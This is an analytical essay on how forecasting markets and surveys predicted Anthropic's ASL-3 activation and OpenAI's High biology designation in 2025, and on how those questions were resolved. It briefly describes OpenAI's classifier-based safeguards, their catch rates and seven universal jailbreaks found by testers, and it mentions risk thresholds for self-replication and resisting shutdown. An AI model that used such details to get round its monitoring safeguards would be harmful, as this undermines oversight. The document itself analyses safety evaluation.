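| 2024 Q2 | 7% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 2024 Q3 | 7% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 2024 Q4 | 11% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 2025 Q1 | 8% | 6% | 11% |
| 2025 Q2 | 10% | 21% | 76% |
| 2025 Q3 | 7% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Any other date | 40% | 27% | 6% |

In the December copy on Manifold, the probabilities for the answers through the second quarter of 2025 add up to 52% (3 + 6 + 7 + 7 + 11 + 8 + 10). The total first passes 50% in that quarter, so the median falls there. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in the middle of that quarter.

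This is less impressive than it looks, because four of those quarters were already over by mid-December 2024 and still held 23 points. An overlooked report from early 2024 could still have won, since Hedgehog would use the date of the first credible evidence even if people only agreed later that it counted. But almost one chance in four is a lot for such a report. Without those 23 points, 76 remain (the prices add up to 99 because of rounding), and only 36 of them are on the quarters up to September 2025, so the median moves into the catch-all answer, which could mean the end of 2025 or 2040.

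A more generous reading is that the traders set these prices in late 2023 or early 2024, when most or all of the quarters lay ahead, and never updated them. In that case the median was a real forecast and a very good one. The capture doesn't show which reading is right.

Only seven people had traded on the market, for a total of 506 mana, so one new trader could change the forecast substantially. By April the market had one more trader and 67 more mana in volume, and the combined probability of the second and third quarters of 2025 had risen from 17% to 48%. Anthropic's February warning probably contributed to the rise, but with so little trading, the change reflects the views of one or two people more than those of a crowd. The April median fell in the third quarter, whether or not one discards the quarters that were already over. This was the last known forecast before the activation, and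 it was slightly late. It gave the correct quarter 21%, or 28% after discarding the past quarters.

After the activation, the price of the second quarter on Manifold rose to 76%. If everyone had accepted Anthropic's announcement as credible evidence of an ASL-3 model, the price should have been close to 100%. Some of the remaining probability was on the first quarter, which rose from 6% to 11%. Perhaps a few traders thought Anthropic's February report on Claude 3.7 might count in retrospect.

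Hedgehog's other date markets concerned the end of the model's training, which can come months before anyone reports it. By February 2025, seven traders in Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* had put 29% on the first quarter of that year and 42% on "Other". Nobody had added an answer for a later quarter, so "Other" covered everything from April onwards. In effect, the traders thought the model was either then in training or still to come, but their bets didn't show how much later it might be.

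This market's rules required a disclosure that explicitly referred to the ASL framework, followed by a six-month wait in case a developer reported an older model that also qualified. On 25 May 2025, Hedgehog provisionally treated Anthropic's announcement as an ASL-3 disclosure and counted the six months from it. The announcement would no longer count if Anthropic decided within that time that Opus 4 needed only ASL-2. Anthropic did not, and Manifold records that the market resolved to "Other" on 24 November.

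Hedgehog and cash treated the same open question in opposite ways. In cash's market, Anthropic had to confirm that Opus 4 was ASL-3 before YES could win, while in Hedgehog's the model counted as ASL-3 unless Anthropic withdrew the label. Traders could hardly have known in advance how a creator would decide, but once the countdown began they put 98% on "Other".

Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system* was stricter, requiring Anthropic to disclose that it had trained a model "and found it to qualify for ASL-3". In an undated copy, 13 traders put a 79% probability on such a model being trained by the end of March 2025, including 30% for the first quarter of 2025. "Never" traded at 4%, but it applied if Anthropic closed down or permanently stopped developing AI. No answer covered the case where Anthropic trained the model and protected it without determining whether it qualified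 for ASL-3.

### Misuse or autonomy

Under Anthropic's 2023 definition, a model could qualify as ASL-3 through either misuse or autonomy. The autonomy route required early signs that the model could copy itself and survive without human help. In Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, Hedgehog asked which route would come first, with YES meaning misuse. The price was 69% in December 2024, 67% in April 2025, and 90% in a later copy of the page, which showed 21 traders.

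Autonomy still had around a third of the probability in the earlier prices, which was reasonable given the 2023 policy. Anthropic planned to test models on tasks that would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as raising money or finding a way through a computer system. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold by passing half of the tasks. That is a low bar, because a model with only a 7% chance of success on each try has a 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, chance of passing a task, and would be expected to pass slightly more than half of them. A commenter in cash's market quoted these rules and concluded that the autonomy criterion "isn't that hard" and would probably be met by 2025.

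Anthropic removed that route in October 2024 because it had come to believe that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. Completing tasks of two to eight hours became a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but not automatically to higher safeguards. The company added a much harder threshold for automating AI research. It also narrowed the misuse route by setting no threshold for cyberattacks, which it had named alongside weapons in 2023 and now promised only to study.

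For about the next six months, Hedgehog's traders were therefore betting on which of two causes would trigger ASL-3 first, although one of them no longer could. The price hardly moved between December and April, even though the policy change should have favoured misuse. Perhaps traders took the market's reference to the 2023 standard literally, or hadn't read the new policy.

Hedgehog dealt with the problem on 1 May 2025, three weeks before the activation, by restating the market's criteria. The market would now resolve YES if Anthropic claimed that a model had passed its CBRN threshold before one passed either the AI research threshold or the software engineering tasks of two to eight hours. Hedgehog thought the tests had survived "more or less as is". That was roughly correct for the tests themselves, since the version of the policy Anthropic had adopted in March kept the checkpoint. But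 their consequences had changed, so the market could now resolve NO because of an autonomy result that wouldn't by itself have given a model ASL-3 safeguards.

The restatement doesn't explain the rise to 90%, because the easier autonomy tasks still counted under it. The copy with that price includes Hedgehog's new criteria but not the first comment about the activation, so the price dates either from the three weeks before 22 May or from very shortly after the news. It was a good forecast if it came before the news, since the precaution concerned weapons, but otherwise traders were only reading the announcement. The 69% and 67% are safer evidence that the crowd leaned towards the right cause without being very sure of it.

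The market remained unresolved even after the cause was known. A trader linked to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* and asked whether it resolved the question. Hedgehog replied, "a bit dicey, but I think not yet", and quoted the same statement that had stopped cash, which said that no verdict had been reached.

Six months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and Hedgehog found the case for it significantly clearer than for earlier models. On Manifold, Hedgehog quoted a sentence from the weapons section of the system card as evidence: "As a result, we determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate." The sentence is literally about safeguards, not about what the model can do. The main difference from May is that it contains no disclaimer. Hedgehog, who found Anthropic's system cards "fairly confusing" on this point, gave traders 24 hours to object. The market's page later listed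 the top traders' profits, as the page for Mowshowitz's resolved market does, so Hedgehog probably resolved it in favour of misuse.

### How the creators treated the precaution

Each creator had to decide what to do with a model that had the safeguards but no finding.

| Market | What the question required | What happened after the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, ASL-3 model released | The creator's judgement that a released model was ASL-3 | YES the next day |
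| cash, announcement | An unhedged assertion by Anthropic | YES planned, then withheld |
| Hedgehog, end of training | A disclosure that a system qualifies | Accepted provisionally, "Other" after six months |
| Hedgehog, credible report | Credible evidence that a model is ASL-3 | 76% on the correct quarter, final resolution unclear |
| Hedgehog, misuse or autonomy | A finding by Anthropic, with its cause | Not accepted, then a plan to resolve on Opus 4.5 |

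Hedgehog's decisions are not quite consistent. On 24 November, the market on the end of training resolved after a countdown that had started with Opus 4. That same day, in Manifold's market on computing power, *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?*, Hedgehog planned to count Opus 4.5 as the first ASL-3 model. The choice of model made no difference to the end-of-training market, as long as Opus 4 finished training after March, because both models then fell under "Other". But it could change the answer to the "credible report" market. If the evidence published with Opus 4 counts, the traders who put 76% on the second quarter of 2025 were right, but if the first credible evidence came with Opus 4.5, the answer is the fourth quarter, which wasn't listed separately.

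## The AI 2025 survey on whether OpenAI would report a High CBRN score

Over the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey that 421 people answered, far more than the 74 traders in the busiest Manifold market on ASL-3. One question was whether OpenAI would report a High score for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk by the end of 2025. The median answer was 30%. The organisers announced in May 2025 that they wouldn't be able to resolve the question, but they resolved it yes after the year ended.

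### Who answered, and when

AI Digest ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project. One of them, Eli Lifland, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Of the eleven questions, five asked about benchmark scores, one about AI companies' revenue, one about public concern, and four about the risk categories OpenAI used at the time.

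The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts*, a progress report the organisers published on 8 May (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). They advertised the survey on Twitter, on their mailing list and among people they knew. Some well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have led their followers to take part.

Epoch AI, which wrote up the final results with the organisers, found that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. The respondents' views were unusual. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The organisers defined this as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that it would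 turn out extremely badly for humanity.

The respondents were not inclined to dismiss AI risk, and Epoch thinks they were probably more bullish about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else. Their median probability that OpenAI would report a High CBRN score was still only 30%, although any bias from these views would probably have raised it.

Respondents could skip questions, so fewer than 421 people produced that figure. Epoch gives no count for the risk questions, but 353 people answered the last benchmark question, just before them, and 317 answered each of the two questions that came after. The CBRN question therefore probably had between 300 and 350 answers.

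The survey's forecasts are also more reliably dated than most of the Manifold prices. Every forecast was in by 20 January 2025, five weeks before Anthropic warned that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. But the survey only records what people thought on the day they answered, so it can't show how they reacted to later news.

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with much better results in mathematics and programming than any earlier model. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 413 forecasters on the survey's leaderboard, of whom 138 answered before the announcement and 275 (two thirds) answered after it.

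The announcement changed some answers considerably. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was below the 24% that o3 scored in December 2024, while later respondents forecast much higher scores. Binksmith and colleagues published before-and-after charts for the risk questions too, but did not state the size of the change for CBRN in the text. The 30% combines both groups, with the later one counting about twice as much.

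### The four risk questions

The organisers based their questions on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first safety framework. Under it, OpenAI scored each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories of risk, once before and once after it added protections, which it called mitigations. For the score before mitigations, its staff tested the most dangerous versions of the model they knew of, including ones they had trained for a particular kind of misuse.

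All four survey questions were about the score before mitigation. OpenAI had promised to release only models that scored Medium or lower after mitigation, so a model that scored High before mitigation could still be released if protections lowered its score enough. Respondents who thought that OpenAI would never release a dangerous model could therefore forecast a High score without contradicting themselves.

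Binksmith and colleagues asked whether, by 31 December 2025, OpenAI would report any AI system "as having a pre-mitigation score of High or higher" for CBRN. The other three questions followed the same pattern, and all four used the level just above the score of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024.

| Risk area | o1-preview's score | Level in the question | Median forecast | Final result |
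|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Void |

The starting scores come from OpenAI's (2024) system card for the o1 models. The organisers' May report swaps o1-preview's scores for CBRN, which was Medium, and cybersecurity, which was Low. The mistake did not affect the resolutions, since each question named its level, but it makes a High in CBRN appear to have been two steps away in 2024 instead of one.

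The step from Medium to High was large. In the 2023 framework, a model was Medium if it gave meaningful extra help to experts who wanted to make a known CBRN weapon. It was High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or enabled "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory university course in biology.

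OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for CBRN risk because it judged that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Biologists with doctorates preferred the model's long answers about biological threats to an expert's more often than not. But OpenAI concluded that the model didn't enable non-experts to create such threats, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace". This was OpenAI's most recent public assessment of the o1 models' biological risk when the survey opened.

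A High score in persuasion required a model to be about as persuasive as what OpenAI called "a country-wide change agent", someone able to sway an election. The respondents thought this was more likely than a High score in CBRN, which may seem odd.

The thresholds in the two Medium questions were easier to meet. In cybersecurity, a model had to make skilled attackers substantially more productive, for example by halving the time they spent on important tasks. In autonomy, the model only had to complete well-specified programming tasks in a small practice project. Forecasters who had seen AI systems improve at programming had good reason to give both questions more than even odds.

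Both levels rose within months. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated the model Medium for autonomy, with CBRN still at Medium and cybersecurity still at Low. Deep research, an OpenAI tool that browses the web and writes reports, then reached Medium for cybersecurity. It solved 70% of OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges, compared with 7.3% for the final version of o1-preview, although the two sets of challenges may not have been identical.

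Neither of these results shows much about whether forecasters can predict higher safeguards. When OpenAI later abolished the Low and Medium levels, it said they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. OpenAI could still release a model as before if its cybersecurity score rose from Low to Medium. Only the CBRN and persuasion questions concerned a level that called for stronger protections, and of those two, only the CBRN question was resolved.

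### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI replaced the framework on 15 April 2025, about three months after the survey closed, and the survey's four categories no longer existed in their old form.

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category. The new framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the company decided that persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria. It said it would address persuasion through rules on how its models behave and how political campaigns may use its products. OpenAI also split up the model autonomy category. It made AI self-improvement a separate category, with thresholds and required safeguards. It moved a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to a list of subjects for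 further research.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the CBRN category and onto the same research list. Its reasons were that much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, that the materials are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It called the remaining category "Biological and Chemical".

This change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI had already concentrated its CBRN tests on biological weapons, which it considered the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. Under the old rules, a model could also be rated High for helping with just one kind of weapon. A respondent considering the question in December 2024 would therefore have been thinking mostly about biology.

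The definition of High changed too. OpenAI dropped the route through experts and new threats, and kept only the stricter version of it that already counted as Critical. For High, that left the route through novices, with new wording:

| | Framework of December 2023 | Framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory course | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
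| What they can then make | A CBRN threat | A known biological or chemical threat |
| Compared with what | Not stated for High; textbooks and search engines for Low | The tools available in 2021 |
| Other route to High | An expert develops a new kind of threat | None |

A model that is High under the new definition is almost certainly High under the old one, because a biological weapon is a CBRN weapon. A "technical background" may mean more training than one introductory course, which would make the new threshold slightly easier to reach. But the definitions overlap enough that a High in the new category was good evidence for a yes on the survey's question.

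However, a model could fall short of the new High threshold and still have been High under the old rules, for instance by helping an expert develop a new but fairly weak threat. OpenAI no longer had any reason to report such a model as High. So if the company had not announced a High score by the end of the year, nobody could have been quite sure that the answer to the original question was no.

OpenAI also stopped giving separate scores before and after mitigation. It now decides first whether a model has the capability and then whether the safeguards are good enough. It bases the first decision on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so the result is much like the old pre-mitigation score.

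The timing of these changes determined which questions could be answered. Deep research and o3-mini had received Medium scores under the old framework, so the cybersecurity and autonomy questions could still be answered. If o3-mini had been released in May, it could not have scored Medium on autonomy, because the framework no longer had a Medium level or an autonomy category.

### From ambiguous to yes

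In their report of 8 May, the organisers announced that the CBRN and persuasion questions would both resolve as ambiguous. Binksmith and colleagues explained briefly that OpenAI now tracked CBRN differently.

The decision made little difference at that point, because OpenAI hadn't reported High. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new framework, the Safety Advisory Group had found that neither model reached High in any category. But the organisers also quoted an earlier warning from OpenAI's report on deep research, in which the company described its models as almost good enough to give novices real help with known biological threats and expected them to cross the threshold soon. A High in the new category was therefore a realistic prospect when the organisers gave up on the question.

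Later that July, OpenAI treated a new model as High in biology as a precaution. In the final results, the CBRN question resolved yes, and the persuasion question stayed void because its category no longer existed. Epoch AI doesn't discuss the organisers' change of mind and refers readers to the survey's page for the reasoning behind each resolution. Lifland was in charge of resolving the questions. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, later checked her forecasts against the updated page and said she "did fine" on the risk questions, without objecting to how they had resolved.

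The organisers most likely resolved the question as yes because, as the two definitions suggest, a High in biology and chemistry is close enough to a High in CBRN. That would also explain why they treated the two doubtful questions differently, since OpenAI did not replace its persuasion category with anything that could have produced a High. The yes seems reasonable, and more informative than a void would have been.

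It has a drawback for anyone scoring the forecasts. Suppose the organisers would have voided the question if OpenAI had never announced a High. If OpenAI reached High, someone who had answered 10% would have lost points and someone who had answered 90% would have gained them. If it didn't, neither would have been scored. Nobody exploited this, because the forecasts were already in, but a question that can end only in yes or void makes low forecasts look worse than they were. The organisers could have avoided the problem by announcing in May that a High in the new category would count as a yes and its absence as a no, despite the small mismatch between the definitions.

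Like the Manifold creators who could trade in their own markets, Lifland had a potential conflict of interest. Lifland took part in the survey while also choosing the scoring method and settling the questions, and so agreed to stay anonymous on the leaderboard. Staff of the AI Futures Project also took part, and one of them, Jonas Vollmer, came tenth. There is no sign that any of this influenced how the CBRN question was settled, and with no money at stake there was little temptation to settle it unfairly.

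### Did OpenAI report a High score?

Epoch AI treats the "yes" outcome as showing what the models could do. It quotes the 2023 definition of High and argues that the forecasters were wrong to doubt that models would give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN weapons, since "GPT-5.2 seems to have met this bar". GPT-5.2 was an OpenAI model from the end of 2025.

OpenAI applied the High safeguards in July as a precaution, without finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

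The question was about what OpenAI would report, not what the models could do or which safeguards they had. The correct answer would have been no if GPT-5.2 could train a novice to make a weapon but OpenAI had failed to notice, and yes if OpenAI had reported a High by mistake. Epoch's judgement about GPT-5.2 therefore supports a yes only if one reads the question as being about the models' real abilities, which is what most people care about but not what the organisers asked.

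The precaution supports a yes if "a score of High" means the level that OpenAI assigns to a model. There is some basis for this reading, because under the 2023 framework the Safety Advisory Group used its judgment to choose a level from the test results, and it was willing to be cautious. It gave o1-preview the same scores after mitigation as before "to err on the side of caution", although the protections might have justified lower ones. Someone who knew this in December 2024 could reasonably have argued that a High assigned out of caution would still count.

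A stricter reader would answer that with o1-preview, OpenAI had decided what the model could do and was being cautious about how far its protections helped, whereas in July 2025 it left open what the model could do. On this reading, "having" a High score requires a finding rather than a precaution, much as cash's market on Manifold required an unhedged announcement. The organisers adopted the strictest reading in May, when they decided that only a CBRN score under the 2023 framework would count. OpenAI had stopped giving those scores, so on that reading the question had no answer.

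The date of the event also depends on whether one uses Epoch's reading or the precautionary one. If the label counts, the event happened in July, about six months after the survey closed. If the capability counts and GPT-5.2 was the first model to have it, the event happened just before the deadline. Both dates fall in 2025, so the choice doesn't affect the answer to a yes-or-no question. The same difficulty with dating arose in Hedgehog's Manifold markets for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

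It does affect how to interpret the 30% forecast. The o1 system card was the most recent description of OpenAI's procedure available to respondents. It says that when a test result nears a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group examines the data more closely and then determines whether the model has reached the level. OpenAI did not describe an option to apply the safeguards without making that determination. Respondents who took the description at face value were estimating the chance that OpenAI would determine that a model had reached the level. Some may have guessed that OpenAI would apply the safeguards before it was sure, but the survey gave them only one answer box for both possibilities.

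## Metaculus on OpenAI before its July 2025 High designation in biology

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses websites, runs code and carries out long tasks for its user. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen "a precautionary approach".

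Nine days before the release, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would report a High score by the end of the year. That looks low, because OpenAI had been warning since February that its models were close to the threshold. But only nine people had answered, and possibly none of them had looked at the question since the winter.

### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI mainly argued that several recent improvements could together take a model over the High threshold, even though each might look minor in isolation. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. A company that compares each new model only with the last one may never see an improvement large enough to make it act.

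The test results fit that description. OpenAI ran most of the tests on a version of the model without its usual refusals.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No better than earlier models | Average human 40%, which even the older GPT-4o beat |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Best of OpenAI's models | Still below the median expert's 42% |
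| Questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | Above 63%, below 80% | 63% is a strong individual expert, 80% the experts' consensus |
| Ten biology questions that need a deep literature search | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose the ten literature questions from those that o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, usually got wrong. Its testers found ChatGPT agent about as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required combining many sources. They thought this gave the model some new abilities that would help an attacker.

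Seven other biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with the model. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that an undergraduate would still lack practical skills and judgement. The model also made errors of detail that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, so this is mixed evidence on whether the model met it.

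OpenAI did run a trial with novices, but it tested them with quizzes. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about making anthrax and the poison abrin, one with ordinary search tools and one with ChatGPT agent. With the model, the average score on abrin rose from 44.7% to 50.5%, and the score on anthrax fell from 37.8% to 36.9%. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect an improvement of 0.6 standard deviations, and its one-sided tests for a larger effect gave p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values that high are fairly good evidence that the true effect was smaller than 0.6.

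However, the contractors used the product with its safeguards in place. The trial therefore shows that the safeguards worked reasonably well against novices, but it provides little evidence of what the model could do without them. Anthropic had removed the safeguards for its own trial in May. OpenAI's card contains no comparable result, even though a trial without safeguards would have been the most direct test of its threshold.

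OpenAI also worded the threshold differently in the card. In the April framework, a High model helps novices "create known biological or chemical threats". In July, OpenAI described its "defined threshold" as helping a novice "create severe biological harm", which sounds harder to meet. A model that helped someone make a small amount of a known toxin might meet the first threshold but not the second.

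An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without the protections. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, listed the decision to classify the model as High without definitive evidence among the practices that other developers should copy.

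OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had recommended the step, although it was not among the options listed for the panel in April.

### The safeguards

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with making weapons and to give only general answers on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Two further models then check every conversation:

1. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns biology. In OpenAI's tests it caught 96% of biological material.
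2. A slower reasoning model examines whatever the classifier passes on and decides whether the user may see it. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

OpenAI also bans users who seek such help and may report extreme cases to the police. It planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI patched them all. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed.

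The High level also requires tighter security around the model's weights. OpenAI described its security measures in general terms, but *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a critique published the following week, pointed out that the company had not said whether they met its own High standard. The critique added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

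OpenAI had already put early versions of many of the July protections against misuse on o3, a model it considered below High. A question about when OpenAI would introduce its stronger biological safeguards would therefore have had no clear date as its answer, unlike a question about the High designation.

### GPT-5 and the later models of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, on 7 August, and treated its reasoning model as High too, but gave a different reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the model "remains on the cusp" of the threshold and that the company applied the label mainly "to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

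SecureBio found GPT-5's reasoning model broadly similar to o3 in its biological abilities. OpenAI had ruled in April that o3 was not High, but it classified the GPT-5 model as High because the company had become more cautious in between. Someone who had predicted every test score correctly could therefore still have got the classification wrong.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 the same way. On 11 December, it again wrote in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it lacked definitive evidence and that its models "remain on the cusp". This makes it harder to accept Epoch AI's view that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the bar, at least as a description of what OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had been using "on the cusp" since February, when it still rated its models Medium, so its published assessment of the capability hardly changed during the year even though the rating did.

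### Five months of warnings

OpenAI gave its first clear warning on 25 February, the day after Anthropic gave a similar warning about its own next model. In the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated its web research tool Medium for CBRN, but said its models were "on the cusp" of High and that it expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future".

In April, OpenAI found that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached High. Later in the same document, it repeated its February warning almost word for word and wrote that it was investing more in safeguards. That passage was more useful to forecasters than the finding, which on its own might have led them to lower their estimates.

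By July 2025, AI had already reached one biological capability years earlier than specialists had generally predicted. Most of the experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* had expected the capabilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040. One of those capabilities was matching a group of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and o3 could do that by April 2025.

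Anthropic then activated ASL-3 in May, which showed that a leading developer would apply its higher safeguards without waiting for a finding.

OpenAI gave its plainest warning on 18 June, writing in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology." Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios the same day that he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*), but OpenAI gave no date.

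The June post also hinted that the decision might be precautionary. OpenAI admitted that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people make biological weapons, and wanted to be "proactive" given the stakes. Still, most readers would have taken the post as a prediction that a model would reach the threshold and that OpenAI would announce it. In that sense, OpenAI's forecast was only half right by the end of the year, because it had applied the label within a month but still hadn't established that a model had reached the threshold.

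### Three crowds on the same question

The AI 2025 survey's question about a High CBRN score also appeared on Metaculus, as *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). A group of Harvard students interested in AI safety answered a second copy, and their forecasts are listed in Metaculus' *Harvard's AI Safety Student Team*. The table lists all three forecasts alongside the warnings.

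| Date in 2025 | Public signal | Forecast of a High score by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | | Survey closes with a median of 30% |
| Mid-February | | Harvard group at 65%, ten forecasters |
| 25 February | OpenAI's models "on the cusp" | |
| April | o3 and o4-mini not High, warning repeated | |
| 22 May | Anthropic activates ASL-3 | |
| 18 June | OpenAI expects upcoming models to reach High | |
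| 8 July | | Metaculus copy of the survey question at 40%, nine forecasters |
| 17 July | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High | |

The Harvard group made the highest forecast, before any of these warnings. Its CBRN question had closed by 22 February, according to a capture from that date. A related persuasion question, for which Metaculus lists the same number of forecasters, ran from 9 to 17 February, so the CBRN question probably ran during the same week.

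The students gave a High score in persuasion a 41% chance, almost the same as the survey's 40%, but thought High in CBRN was much more likely, so they weren't simply more confident about everything. The survey's respondents had thought High in persuasion was the more likely of the two. The students' forecast was good, but they were ten people from one group who may well have discussed the questions together. The six who answered another question gave a 71% chance that advanced AI would be extremely bad for humanity. People who were that worried about AI would probably have given a high number whatever the evidence, so this one success doesn't show that they had better information.

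The 40% forecast is harder to interpret. The nine forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts on Metaculus running from 25% to 65%. If they had all read OpenAI's June post, 40% was too low, because the company expected its next models to reach High, nearly six months of the year remained, and Anthropic had just shown that a developer might activate higher safeguards before it was certain they were needed.

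The forecasters may not have read it. The question opened on 4 December 2024, during the survey, and Metaculus based its "spot" score only on the forecast standing at a set time on 9 December. Anyone who cared mainly about that score had no reason to return afterwards. In May, the survey's organisers announced that they would void their own version of the question. Metaculus was still accepting forecasts on its copy in July, but a forecaster who knew of the announcement might reasonably have stopped updating. Metaculus was displaying 40% before the release, but that figure could easily consist mostly of forecasts made in the winter.

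### The fall to 10%

A year later, on 16 July 2026, the Metaculus page showed a forecast of 10% for the same question. It still showed no outcome, more than six months after the scheduled resolution. Forecasting was due to end on 31 December 2025, so the forecast probably dropped between July and December 2025, when OpenAI treated four models in a row as High.

Metaculus gives no reason for the fall. Probably, forecasters took the question literally. It required a "pre-mitigation score" of High on CBRN, and OpenAI had abolished both that score and that category in April. OpenAI had also repeatedly denied having definitive evidence. On a strict reading, the chance of a yes was close to zero by December, and a 10% forecast allows for the chance that an administrator would read the question more loosely. Alternatively, most of the nine forecasters may have withdrawn their forecasts, leaving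 one or two low ones. The later page shows no forecaster count, so this can't be checked.

The CBRN question's lack of a resolution doesn't show which reading was right. Metaculus did resolve another question in the same set, on a Medium score in cybersecurity, as yes. That was an easy case, because OpenAI had given deep research exactly that score under the old framework. The CBRN question may have stayed open because it was harder, but it may also have been forgotten, as some of these questions seem to have been. The Harvard group's copy of the cybersecurity question was still unresolved on Metaculus in June 2026, with the forecast at 90%, although the answer had been known for more than a year.

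The identically worded question therefore resolved yes in the survey but was still unresolved on Metaculus as of July 2026, and the last Metaculus prediction leaned towards no.

### A date from one forecaster

A newer Metaculus question, *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), had forecasters predict dates for OpenAI's revised categories. It opened on 1 July 2025, sixteen days before the designation. The prediction for High in biology and chemistry was 14 April 2026, and the prediction for Critical, the level above, was 16 August 2027.

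The first date was about nine months late, measured against the release of ChatGPT agent. But only one person had answered, so the "community prediction" was that person's guess. A second person answering "August 2025" would have moved it by months.

The single date is only a median, so it also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Someone whose median is April 2026 thinks there is a 50% chance of the event happening before then, and could well have given 2025 a probability of 25% or more.

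The forecaster may not have been thinking much about biology in particular. A matching question about cybersecurity, also answered by one person, had a forecast of 20 April 2026 for High, only six days after the biology forecast, even though OpenAI had explicitly warned about biology. If the same person answered both, the close dates suggest they may have entered roughly the same guess twice. The cybersecurity guess turned out to be quite good. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company first applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model on 5 March 2026. One near miss and one large miss, possibly from a single guess, are not enough to judge anyone's skill.

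The biology date may not have been late, because the question is when OpenAI will report that a system "has achieved" High, and OpenAI had reported only that it was treating one as if it had. Metaculus still showed the April date on 16 November, four months after the designation. Perhaps the forecaster believed that a precaution didn't count, but more likely nobody had looked at the question again.

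### Which High threshold would come first

Zvi Mowshowitz, who created the ASL-3 markets on Manifold, also ran a market there called *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*. It uses OpenAI's definitions from December 2023 and counts models from any developer, even unreleased ones. Five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the prices were as follows.

| Threshold reached first | Price |
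|---|---|
| Carrying out new machine learning work that speeds up self-improvement | 23% |
| Persuading people as well as someone who can sway a country | 19% |
| Helping an undergraduate with introductory training create a known CBRN threat | 17% |
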